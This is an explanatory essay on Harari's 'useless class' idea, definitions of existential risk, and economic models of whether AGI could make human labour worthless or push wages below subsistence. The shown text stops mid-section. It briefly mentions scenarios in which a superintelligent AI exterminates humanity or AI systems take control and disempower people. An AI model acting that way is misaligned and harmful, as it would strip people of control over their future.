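# The "useless class" and existential risk: could AI make human labour redundant, and would that threaten survival?

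## What is the "useless class", and when is a danger existential?

The "useless class" is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's term for people who have no value to the economic and political system, even if they matter to their families and friends. He popularised the term in his book *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016. Harari thinks that artificial intelligence (AI) could push very large numbers of people into this class during this century. Earlier fears about machines mostly concerned particular trades, such as weaving or farm work, whose workers could eventually find other jobs. Harari fears that AI may leave displaced workers with no other work to move into, and that states and employers that no longer need people may stop looking after them.

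Discussions of AI often pair the fear of mass joblessness with the fear that AI could end humanity. Joblessness alone, however widespread, does not kill a species or close off its future. Whether it could lead to an existential catastrophe depends on what "existential" means.

### Harari's argument

In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) argues that every animal, including humans, is a collection of algorithms shaped by natural selection. A calculation gives the same answer on any material, so two beads plus two beads make four on a wooden abacus or a plastic one. Harari concludes that there is no reason to think living things can do anything that machines will never match. This conclusion is about what is possible in principle, and it doesn't cover when such machines might exist or what they would cost.

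Harari adds that a machine can take over a job without having anything like a whole human mind. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and bandage wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does much more specialised work, so a machine only has to outperform them at the few abilities that work requires.

Harari accepts that past waves of automation did not produce lasting mass unemployment. He attributes this to the old machines competing with people mainly in manual skills, which left people able to move to mental work. AI now competes in cognitive skills as well. In a 2018 passage quoted at length in *A New Useless Class?* (Collins, 2018), he wrote that "we don't know of any third kind of skill" in which humans will always have an edge. The claim is disputable, if only because people sometimes keep work that a machine could do better.

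Harari expects new jobs to appear, but says they will only help if humans do them better than computers. Retraining is a further obstacle. In a New York talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he pointed out that farm workers who moved to car factories, and factory workers who moved to supermarket tills, went from one low-skill job to another. A cashier who loses her job at 50 would find it much harder to become a software engineer.

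Harari uses chess to answer another reply, that people will work in teams with AI. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of humans and computers played better than computers alone. By 2017 the human partners had lost most of their value. In December of that year Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game in four hours, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion, winning 28 and drawing 72. Collins is even less hopeful about teams. He notes that computers could beat most people at chess decades before they could beat Kasparov, and that a person who can overrule an algorithm makes its results worse more often than better, though he calls the evidence underdeveloped.

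Harari took his figures from a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation. They estimated which occupations computers could take over, and left the timing open. Harari overstated their findings by presenting the figures as the probability that people in each occupation would lose their jobs by 2033, for example 99 per cent for telemarketers and 0.7 per cent for archaeologists.

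The political half of the argument is about why states care for their populations. In the New York talk, Harari described the 19th and 20th centuries as the age of the masses. Even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools, hospitals and sewage systems, he said, because their leaders needed millions of healthy, literate soldiers and workers. The best armies now rely on small numbers of specialists and drones, and he thinks the civilian economy may change in the same way. The result would be a class with "no military or economic usefulness and, therefore, also no political power".

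Cruz (2019), in *A frightening world of tomorrow*, quotes Harari's argument in *Homo Deus* that workers replaced by algorithms would also lose political power. Millions of drivers can form unions, strike and vote as a bloc, but once a single algorithm replaces them, their power passes to the corporations that own it. Elites in the 20th century had a stake in fixing the problems of the poor. In the 21st, Harari suggests, the most efficient course for elites might be to abandon the poor, whom he likens to "third class carriages" on a train.

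This is why Harari considers irrelevance worse than exploitation. An exploiter needs the people he exploits, and they can refuse to work. Twentieth-century socialists taught workers how to turn that economic importance into political influence. As Harari wrote in *Nature* in 2017, people without economic value "might have to struggle against irrelevance rather than exploitation", and the old methods would not help them. Smith's *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* reports a 2016 London talk in which Harari argued that machines are more likely to push people aside than to destroy them, but that being irrelevant may be worse than being destroyed. He gave a psychological reason as well as the political one, saying that happiness depends on a sense that one's life has meaning and that he doubted leisure would provide it.

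Harari expects outcomes to differ between countries. In New York he said he was "not so worried about the Swedes", whose government would probably tax the big companies and pay people an income. He saw no similar support for textile workers in Bangladesh, because he did not believe the United States would tax Google and Amazon to help them. He also told the audience that these were possibilities, not forecasts.

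Harari still held to that in 2025, when a journalist asked him about the useless class. He said he does not believe in technological determinism and that societies have many choices about how to use AI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*. But his emphasis has changed. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI systems to immigrants who "will take many human jobs", but spoke for much longer about AI's mastery of language, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He asked the leaders in the audience whether their countries should let AI systems own property and run companies as legal persons.

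Harari explained the reason more clearly in May, in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. A horse at a market can see one person hand another a coin, he said, but it cannot understand money, so it cannot understand why its life has just changed. He expects AI to build a financial system that leaves humans in the same position, where one company fires you, another hires you, and nobody can tell you why. His remedy, recorded in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026), is a law that denies AI legal personhood. Klein objected that personhood could also be a way to hold someone accountable. In August Harari told The Economist that AI would get the upper hand within ten years if development kept accelerating, but that this was not inevitable, because people were still in control in 2026. *ИИ нас победит* (ИноСМИ, 2026) is a Russian translation of that interview.

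In the 2017 version, a small elite owns the algorithms and everyone else loses out. In the 2026 version, presidents and central bankers lose control too. Harari had already allowed for this when he told the New York audience that authority might in the long run pass "even from the elite to the algorithms". The difference matters greatly for survival, because the 2026 version leaves no humans, not even an elite, deciding what happens.

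Another objection is that the word "useless" demeans people by measuring them by what they produce. By that measure, infants, most pensioners and stay-at-home parents are useless too. The usual defence is that Harari describes how a system would treat people, not what they are worth. That is true of most of what he writes, but it fits the *Homo Deus* extract less well. There he denies the class "even artistic value" and asks what is sacred about "useless bums" who spend their days in virtual reality. He asks this to warn that such lives would undermine the liberal belief in the sacredness of human life, but the phrase is still his. "Economic redundancy" is a more neutral term for the economic part of the idea. It means that people's work could stop without a noticeable loss of output.

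### When a danger is existential

Harari treats his scenario as separate from extinction. In the same extract, he mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns that humans might never become useless, because an AI more intelligent than they are might exterminate them first.

Bostrom also supplied the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013): one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Both definitions cover more than extinction. Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which people can never recover,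 and a dystopia from which they can never escape.

The possible harms from AI that replaces human work fall into three grades:

- Hardship: people lose income, security or status, perhaps on a huge scale, but they or their descendants can recover.
- Lasting disempowerment: people permanently lose the ability to command resources or to influence what happens. It is relative if they remain well off, and absolute if they cannot secure basic needs.
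- Extinction: no humans are left.

Mass unemployment alone counts as hardship. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression. By 1944, in a war economy, unemployment was little more than 1 per cent. The Depression ruined many lives, but the country kept its institutions and its ability to change course. Mass unemployment could still be what Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one.

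A permanent loss of power is different. Suppose that a few owners run an economy of AI systems, that machines also do the work of soldiers and police, and that everyone else lives on a monthly payment. If the owners halve the payment, nobody can strike, because nobody's work matters, and nobody can overthrow the owners. Everyone is alive, and perhaps no one is hungry, but if no later generation can change the arrangement, most of humanity has permanently lost its say over the future. According to IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари*, a report of October 2026, Harari says that the danger is a world in which humans live much as livestock do now, not robots that shoot people in the street. His comparison describes a loss of power rather than extinction, since cattle are in no danger of dying out.

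Such a case counts as existential only if the loss is permanent and the outcome is drastically worse than what humanity could otherwise have had. Past tyrannies were not permanent, because rulers died, soldiers deserted and economies failed. Anyone who considers disempowerment as bad as extinction therefore has to explain why AI would stop such things from ending it. Whether the outcome is drastically worse is partly a judgement about values. A person who cares mainly about comfort will judge a rich and powerless humanity less harshly than one who cares about self-government. The outcome is power concentration if a few people hold the power that others lose, and the disempowerment of humanity as a whole if AI systems hold it.

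### Unemployment, redundancy and powerlessness

Harari's argument runs from losing work to losing value to losing power, which are distinct losses that are easy to confuse. An unemployed person has no job and is looking for one. A welder between two contracts is unemployed, but the economy still has plenty of use for her. People can also be redundant without being unemployed, for instance where a law obliges a firm to keep staff whose tasks a machine already does.

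Political powerlessness is also distinct from economic uselessness. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet in many democracies politicians court them more eagerly than any other group of voters. Enslaved people on cotton plantations produced great wealth but had no political power. Pensioners, however, live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and nobody has yet seen a democracy in which almost no one's work was needed.

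A few other terms come up constantly in this debate:

- Labour share: the part of national income that people receive for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. Wages can rise while the labour share falls: 60 per cent of an income of 100 is 60, and 30 per cent of an income of 300 is 90.
- AGI (artificial general intelligence): AI able to do all economically valuable work. Usage varies, and the podcast of the World Economic Forum describes AGI more loosely, as AI smarter than humans at just about everything.
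- Compute: the computing resources that run AI systems, chiefly specialised chips in data centres.
- Alignment: how far an AI system does what people want. Some writers use the word of institutions too, and ask how far a government or a market does what people want.
- Universal basic income (UBI): a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work.

### How others describe the worry

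Economists tend to discuss wages and income distribution before uselessness. Tyler Cowen thinks mass unemployment is the less reasonable expectation, even with AGI. He argues that many jobs will still require humans and that comparative advantage will apply, so people can specialise in whatever they are least bad at relative to machines. He expects total leisure to rise, though he is unsure over what period. According to the newsletter AI Central, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said at Davos in 2026 that AI is squeezing middle-class workers whose jobs it does not enhance, while pay grows at the top. In the terms above, that counts only as hardship for some people.

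The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) also argues, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no milestone in a company's laboratory will put everyone out of work at once, even though he takes seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself. He does expect future jobs to be radically different.

The leaders of AI companies make much larger claims. According to Gresham College's *The Future of Work*, those at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind believe that within a decade they will build AI that outperforms people at every economically useful task. Dario Amodei of Anthropic speaks of both cures for cancer and "immense and grave risks". Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, expects less disruption. Munis (2026), in *Palantir CEO says AI 'will destroy' humanities jobs*, reports him saying at Davos that AI "will destroy" humanities jobs but leave "more than enough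 jobs" for people with vocational training. Elon Musk's answer to mass unemployment is for the government to send cheques to those who lose their jobs. Harari, who discussed the proposal with The Economist, pointed out that Musk also expects AI to control the world within ten years, which makes it unclear who would send the cheques.

Writers on AI safety have usually treated jobs as a side issue. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which criticises their case, traces the classic argument to the mathematician I. J. Good and to Bostrom. In this argument, AI improves itself in an "intelligence explosion" until it becomes a superintelligence far beyond human ability, then kills us because its goals differ from ours. The argument does not require anyone to lose a job first. Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who now campaigns on the dangers of technology, is much closer to Harari.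 Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "this is the last moment that human political power will matter". He argues that once a country's income comes almost entirely from AI companies, the state no longer needs its people and they "become the useless class". Political scientists know a version of this problem from oil producers. They use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxes from its people's work.

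### Does talk of extinction distract from job loss?

Some critics want people to stop discussing extinction altogether. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was doing harm in the present. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial at length. Such calls rest on the empirical claim that attention is limited and that discussing extinction takes it away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

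Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would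 be.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms, by 0.18. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. This pointed towards distraction, but it fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group in the third experiment, participants judged immediate harms more likely than existential ones and AI more capable of causing them, but they judged the impact of the two about equal.

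This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about jobs. Many critics are more concerned with the effect of years of coverage and with where governments and funders put their time and money. The experiments are weaker evidence on those questions, because participants saw a handful of headlines once and answered straight away. The experiments also grouped job loss with bias and misinformation, so they do not isolate job loss. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the result as support for a general rule that someone who worries about one danger from AI tends to worry about others too.

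In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described nearby harms, such as disruption to employment, relationships and mental health. They argue that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in such a scenario.

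## Could human labour lose its economic value?

Harari's argument begins with people losing their value to the economy. Economists have argued for two centuries about whether machines could cause that. Machines have never made most people's work worthless, although they did do that to horses. In recent models of an economy with AGI, wages stay above zero even if machines can do everything. But wages might stop growing while the rest of the economy grows rapidly, and in some conditions they would fall below the cost of staying alive.

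### Two centuries of warnings

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first thought that machinery was good for everyone. He reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but their employer would still have the capital that used to pay them and would hire them to make something else. By 1821 he had changed his mind. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added that year to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he argued that a machine could increase a country's profits and rents and at the same time "render the population redundant".

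His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, and he keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. By the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages instead of £13,000. He is no poorer, but more than half of his workers have lost their jobs.

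In a second example, a farmer who employs 100 men finds that the food for 50 of them could instead feed horses, which would bring him a larger return. He gains by switching, but those 50 men lose their work and the food that supported them.

Ricardo still did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually and that the extra profits lead to savings that eventually employ more people. He also argued that a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, while capital that stayed at home would always create some demand for labour, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Machinery did need people in 1821, but with AGI it no longer would.

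At the start of the Great Depression, John Maynard Keynes warned readers of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that they would hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off and a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy their need to work, but he said little about who would own the machines.

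The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief was less confident. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he noted that American manufacturing workers had absorbed much of the effect of earlier machines by working shorter hours. Their average week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. It then stopped falling, and he expected future labour-saving to cause unemployment instead. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift.

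Leontief also used horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. As tractors replaced horses on farms, the harvest per remaining horse rose, so by that measure horses became more productive until they disappeared. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that there were reasons to believe human labour would not remain the principal factor of production. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the role of workers would shrink as the role of horses had. But he had also written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. His hope therefore rested on political power, which Harari expects people to lose along with their economic value.

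Leontief's forecast failed, at least on the timescale he had in mind. US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has mostly been far below that since. But the history of the horse is less comforting, as the forum post *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains. A horse towing a canal boat could pull about 50 times as much as a horse with a cart, yet canals did not make horses redundant, because cheaper transport led people to ship more. In three years, railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day to one, but they also brought so many goods and passengers to stations that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

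Predictions made before 1900 that working horses would become obsolete were wrong for the same reasons that predictions of the end of human work have been wrong. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly all their work. Farmers could still read in a 1915 tractor sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs, but by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 per cent from its peak. The long record of workers remaining useful when machines could do only part of their work is therefore weak evidence about what happens when machines can do nearly all of it.

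### Why people kept their jobs

Economists usually explain why work survives automation with a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed much of the modern version. When a bakery buys a machine that kneads dough, for example, its bakers lose that task, which economists call the displacement effect. Bread also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, which raises demand for workers in the tasks the machine cannot do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks also appear, such as repairing the machine or decorating elaborate cakes that customers could not afford before.

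Wages fall when displacement outweighs the other two effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the worst case "so-so" automation, which replaces workers while barely improving productivity. A self-checkout till that is only slightly cheaper than a cashier would be an example.

New tasks have been a major source of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the occupations people write on their forms. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. New titles accounted for 74 per cent of professional employment and 46 per cent of employment in factory production.

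The 60 per cent figure is approximate. The Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so if a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, the researchers assumed that a tenth of its workers held them. Some of the jobs also existed before their titles entered the index. "Sommelier" was added only in 2010, when the job had become common enough for its own entry.

Autor and colleagues also matched the text of US patents to occupations. They separated inventions that resemble what workers do, such as an automatic mail-sorting machine, from those that improve what an occupation produces, such as a method of strengthening fingernails. Inventions that improved an occupation's output led to new job titles and more employment, while those that resembled workers' tasks, and so were likely to replace them, reduced employment and created no new titles. To check that the inventions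 caused these changes, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern.

Their results also suggest that automation's harm to demand for workers has grown since 1980, while the boost from the other inventions has not. The researchers say their measures are too rough to settle this. Before 1980, many of the new jobs were in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, they have mostly been professional jobs for graduates and low-paid service jobs for people without degrees.

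Even when new work comes, it can take longer than a working life. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 per cent. Wages grew much faster later in the century, but that was too late for a handloom weaver who had lost his trade in 1810.

A falling labour share is a poor guide to whether human labour is losing its economic value, because wages can rise while the share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and eleven other rich countries, a lower labour share would raise average wages, and that its decline accounted for about 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This result assumes competitive markets. If the share falls because large firms have gained the power to pay less or charge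 more, workers lose. The estimates also cannot show what happens as the share approaches zero, because they come from economies that still needed nearly everyone's labour.

New tasks may not protect workers from AGI. Past inventions created work for people because only people could do it. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, two economists who model the arrival of AGI, point out that most new tasks require old abilities in a new combination. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it. If machines can do each of those steps, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

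### What comparative advantage does not promise

Cowen expects work to last because of comparative advantage, an idea that also goes back to Ricardo. It holds that even when one party is better at everything, both gain if each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least. The better party's time is limited, so doing one task means giving up another. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this to AI, which is limited by compute as humans are by time. If the chips that answer telephones could be designing drugs instead, it may make economic sense to have people answer the telephones.

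Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that the law of comparative advantage "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks to perform. The economist Noah Smith is more cautious. In his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he complains that readers thought he was promising good jobs for ever, when he had said only that they were possible.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a calculation to show why such a promise would fail. In one day a horse can plough 1 acre or carry goods for 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but ploughing an acre means 5 fewer ton-miles of transport for the horse and 10 fewer for the tractor, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should have the horse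 plough one, which frees the tractor to carry an extra 10 ton-miles.

The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer. If that much haulage earns less than it costs to feed and stable the horse, the farmer will get rid of it, even though it still has a comparative advantage.

The same reasoning applies to wages: when a person takes over a task from an AI system, their work is worth as much as the compute it frees. That could be a great deal if compute is scarce and expensive, or very little if it is cheap. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a forum post, argues that comparative advantage does not imply any particular wage level, number of jobs or distribution of the gains. Ricardo was also thinking of trade between countries with roughly fixed populations, whereas the owners of AI can keep building more of it.

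### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) worked out when wages would rise and when they would collapse. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of compute a machine would use. Walking over rough ground takes far more compute than adding up a spreadsheet, though people find walking effortless. People can do every task in the model, while capital (machines, buildings and equipment of all kinds) can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as technology improves. The tasks complement each other, so having plenty of one is of little use without the others.

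Each step up the ranking has two effects. It raises output, because plentiful machines take over a task from scarce workers. It also pushes the workers into fewer remaining tasks, where they compete with each other. At first the gain in output is larger and wages rise. Later the crowding is larger and they fall. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either gets the same amount of a task done. People earn more than machines only as long as

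K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With equal amounts of capital and labour, a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital until machines can do half of all tasks. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that threshold rises to ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent. Past the threshold, a unit of each earns the same. Wages can fall abruptly. In one of the ten-to-one examples, they climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon start to fall, eventually by about 85 per cent.

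Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which raises the right-hand side of the inequality, and investment, which raises the left. If there will always be harder tasks that only people can do, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of such tasks shrinks. The critical speed is the rate at which the capital stock can grow in the long run, (A − ρ − δ)/η. A is output per unit of capital, ρ is how impatient households are, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η is how reluctant households are to postpone consumption.

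With Korinek and Suh's illustrative values, the critical speed is 18 per cent a year. Wages rise forever if the human share of tasks shrinks more slowly than that, and collapse if it shrinks faster. They rise fastest when the share shrinks by 9 per cent a year, because slower automation wastes capital and faster automation outpaces investment.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and saving cannot prevent wages from collapsing. Korinek and Suh consider such a limit plausible because the human brain has finite computing power. By their figures, wages fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year.

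They simulated four cases:

- In business as usual, the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and output and wages both grow much as they did in the last century.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- If that takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough new capital exists to make workers scarce again.

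These are illustrations, and the dates depend entirely on the assumptions. Two extensions change the results in opposite directions. When production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that scarcity eventually limits how much investment can raise output, and wages fall even in the business-as-usual case. Wages can rise again after the collapse when machines also do research, because technology then improves so fast that even a fully replaceable worker produces more.

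Wages need not collapse for everyone at once. If some people can do more complex tasks than others, the shrinking group who can still do what machines can't will earn more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

### When compute sets the wage

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who helped develop the task model, asks what people would earn in the long run if AGI existed. He assumes that AGI can do any kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

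Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so unless more of it gets done, either the economy stops growing or the work becomes infinitely valuable. Growing food, producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and literature. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. The human workforce is limited, so any bottleneck that depended on people alone would hold back everything else.

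Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't guarantee that AI will specialise in some essential tasks and leave others to humans. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the smaller partner can sell.

Wages then depend on the price of compute. Suppose that replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 1,000 units of compute at 2 cents each. No employer would pay her more than $20 an hour. Competition between employers would also keep her wage from falling below $20, because at any lower wage hiring her would be cheaper than buying the compute. If a better program could do the same work with 500 units, her wage would fall to $10. People who do supplementary work that no machine does would also earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since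 otherwise someone would replace them.

When all work is bottleneck work, the formula for the whole economy is simple:

Y = A(Q + H).

If compute can do all the work people do, output is Y = A(Q + H), where Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute needed to do all human work, and A is the output of each unit of compute. As compute grows, total wages stay fixed at A × H, and labour's share of output, H/(Q + H), tends to zero.

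Suppose labour contributes 10 units of output and compute contributes 90, for a total of 100. The labour share is 10 per cent. If compute's contribution grows to 990, output rises to 1,000 and the labour share falls to 1 per cent. Workers still earn 10, so they gain nothing from the tenfold increase in output, and if they all stopped working, output would drop by only 1 per cent. They are fully employed but meet the definition of economic redundancy. Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", whereas in the world he describes nobody would notice.

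It is hard to judge from his figures how soon such a world might arrive, because a program may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the machines. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

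Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before and could earn their old wages. In a competitive economy that already makes the best use of everyone, moving them cannot raise total output. They must therefore have been producing at least as much in the AGI economy, so their wages there must be at least as high.

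The guarantee covers total wages, so individual workers can still lose. If a shortage of compute slows automation, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the methods still have to be discovered, a firm can automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and wages for that work can drop suddenly. Workers whose tasks have not yet been automated may meanwhile earn very high pay.

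### Why the two models disagree

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model and never fall below their old level in Restrepo's, but much of the difference comes from the starting point. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, a worker whom machines can fully replace earns as much as a worker in an economy without machines. Wages collapse in their model because they fall to that level from the higher wages people earn while machines can do many tasks but not all of them. People in 2026 live in that middle period, so a return to the wages of a world without machines would be a disaster for them.

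The models also differ on whether some work will always be beyond machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise forever only if some will. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can do any work. In his model, compute can be so scarce that people keep doing a task for years after machines become able to do it, whereas in Korinek and Suh's main model capital can move into a task as soon as machines can do it.

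The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo's approach in *Discussion*, a published reply, but consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than he does. They note that moving to full automation from today's partial automation differs from moving there from no automation. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The economists also doubt that employers would keep paying workers what they contribute if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

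Another of their objections concerns the assumption of constant returns to scale, which here means that doubling both labour and compute doubles output. This assumption would fail if production also needed rare minerals, space or energy that AI could not make more plentiful. Restrepo accepts that his proof would then fail too, because the zone without AGI would have to compete with everyone else for those resources. He replies that AI would help to expand their supply, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor", he writes, but many people own no land.

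Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will keep growing cheaply. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 per cent a year in the decade to 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues argue that for many tasks, AI may remain more expensive than a person long after it becomes capable. They cite an estimate, which covers only computer vision, that people would stay cheaper than AI in many tasks for decades even if AI's costs halved every year. This is a good argument that full automation could come slowly, but it does not affect what wages would be once it came.

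### How an unchanged wage can stop feeding people

The claim that AGI could push wages below subsistence depends on those scarce resources. In the earlier example, workers earned 10 units both before and after compute grew from 90 to 990. Suppose they need 6 units to live: 4 for things that depend on land and energy, such as food, housing and heating, and 2 for everything else. They have 4 units to spare.

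The owners of compute are now eleven times richer, and they want land and energy for data centres and power stations as well as for houses. Suppose that this triples the price of everything that depends on land and energy. The workers' necessities now cost 14, made up of 12 for things that depend on land and energy and 2 for everything else, but the workers still earn 10. Even if AI made everything else free, they would need 12. Their pay hasn't fallen and the economy is ten times larger, but they can no longer live on their wages. In this example, that happens once land and energy more than double in price.

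Ricardo's farmer did the same thing on a small scale when he gave the food of 50 men to horses. Real horses suffered less from this problem. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, and horses became redundant anyway, probably because stabling and care did not get cheaper as hay did. AI could lower the cost of living much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse. If it led to abundant energy and much more productive farms, the price of necessities might never triple. The result depends on whether AI increases the supply of such things faster than its owners increase their demand for them, which no economic law settles in advance.

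In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) contrasts this possibility with two centuries in which automation and wages grew together. Later that year, he and two co-authors at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, published *Life after work* (2025). They accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence but expect most people to be much better off, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments. Wages are indeed only one source of income, but a person with no investments and no government payments would still have only their wage, and low wages endanger people's lives when they have no other claim on food, land or energy.

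### Would people pay for human work?

Both models could be too pessimistic if customers want some things only from a human. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, first suggests that the "relational sector" might stay scarce, meaning work whose value lies in the human relationship. Most of the jobs that remain for horses are similar, since horse races and pony rides need actual horses.

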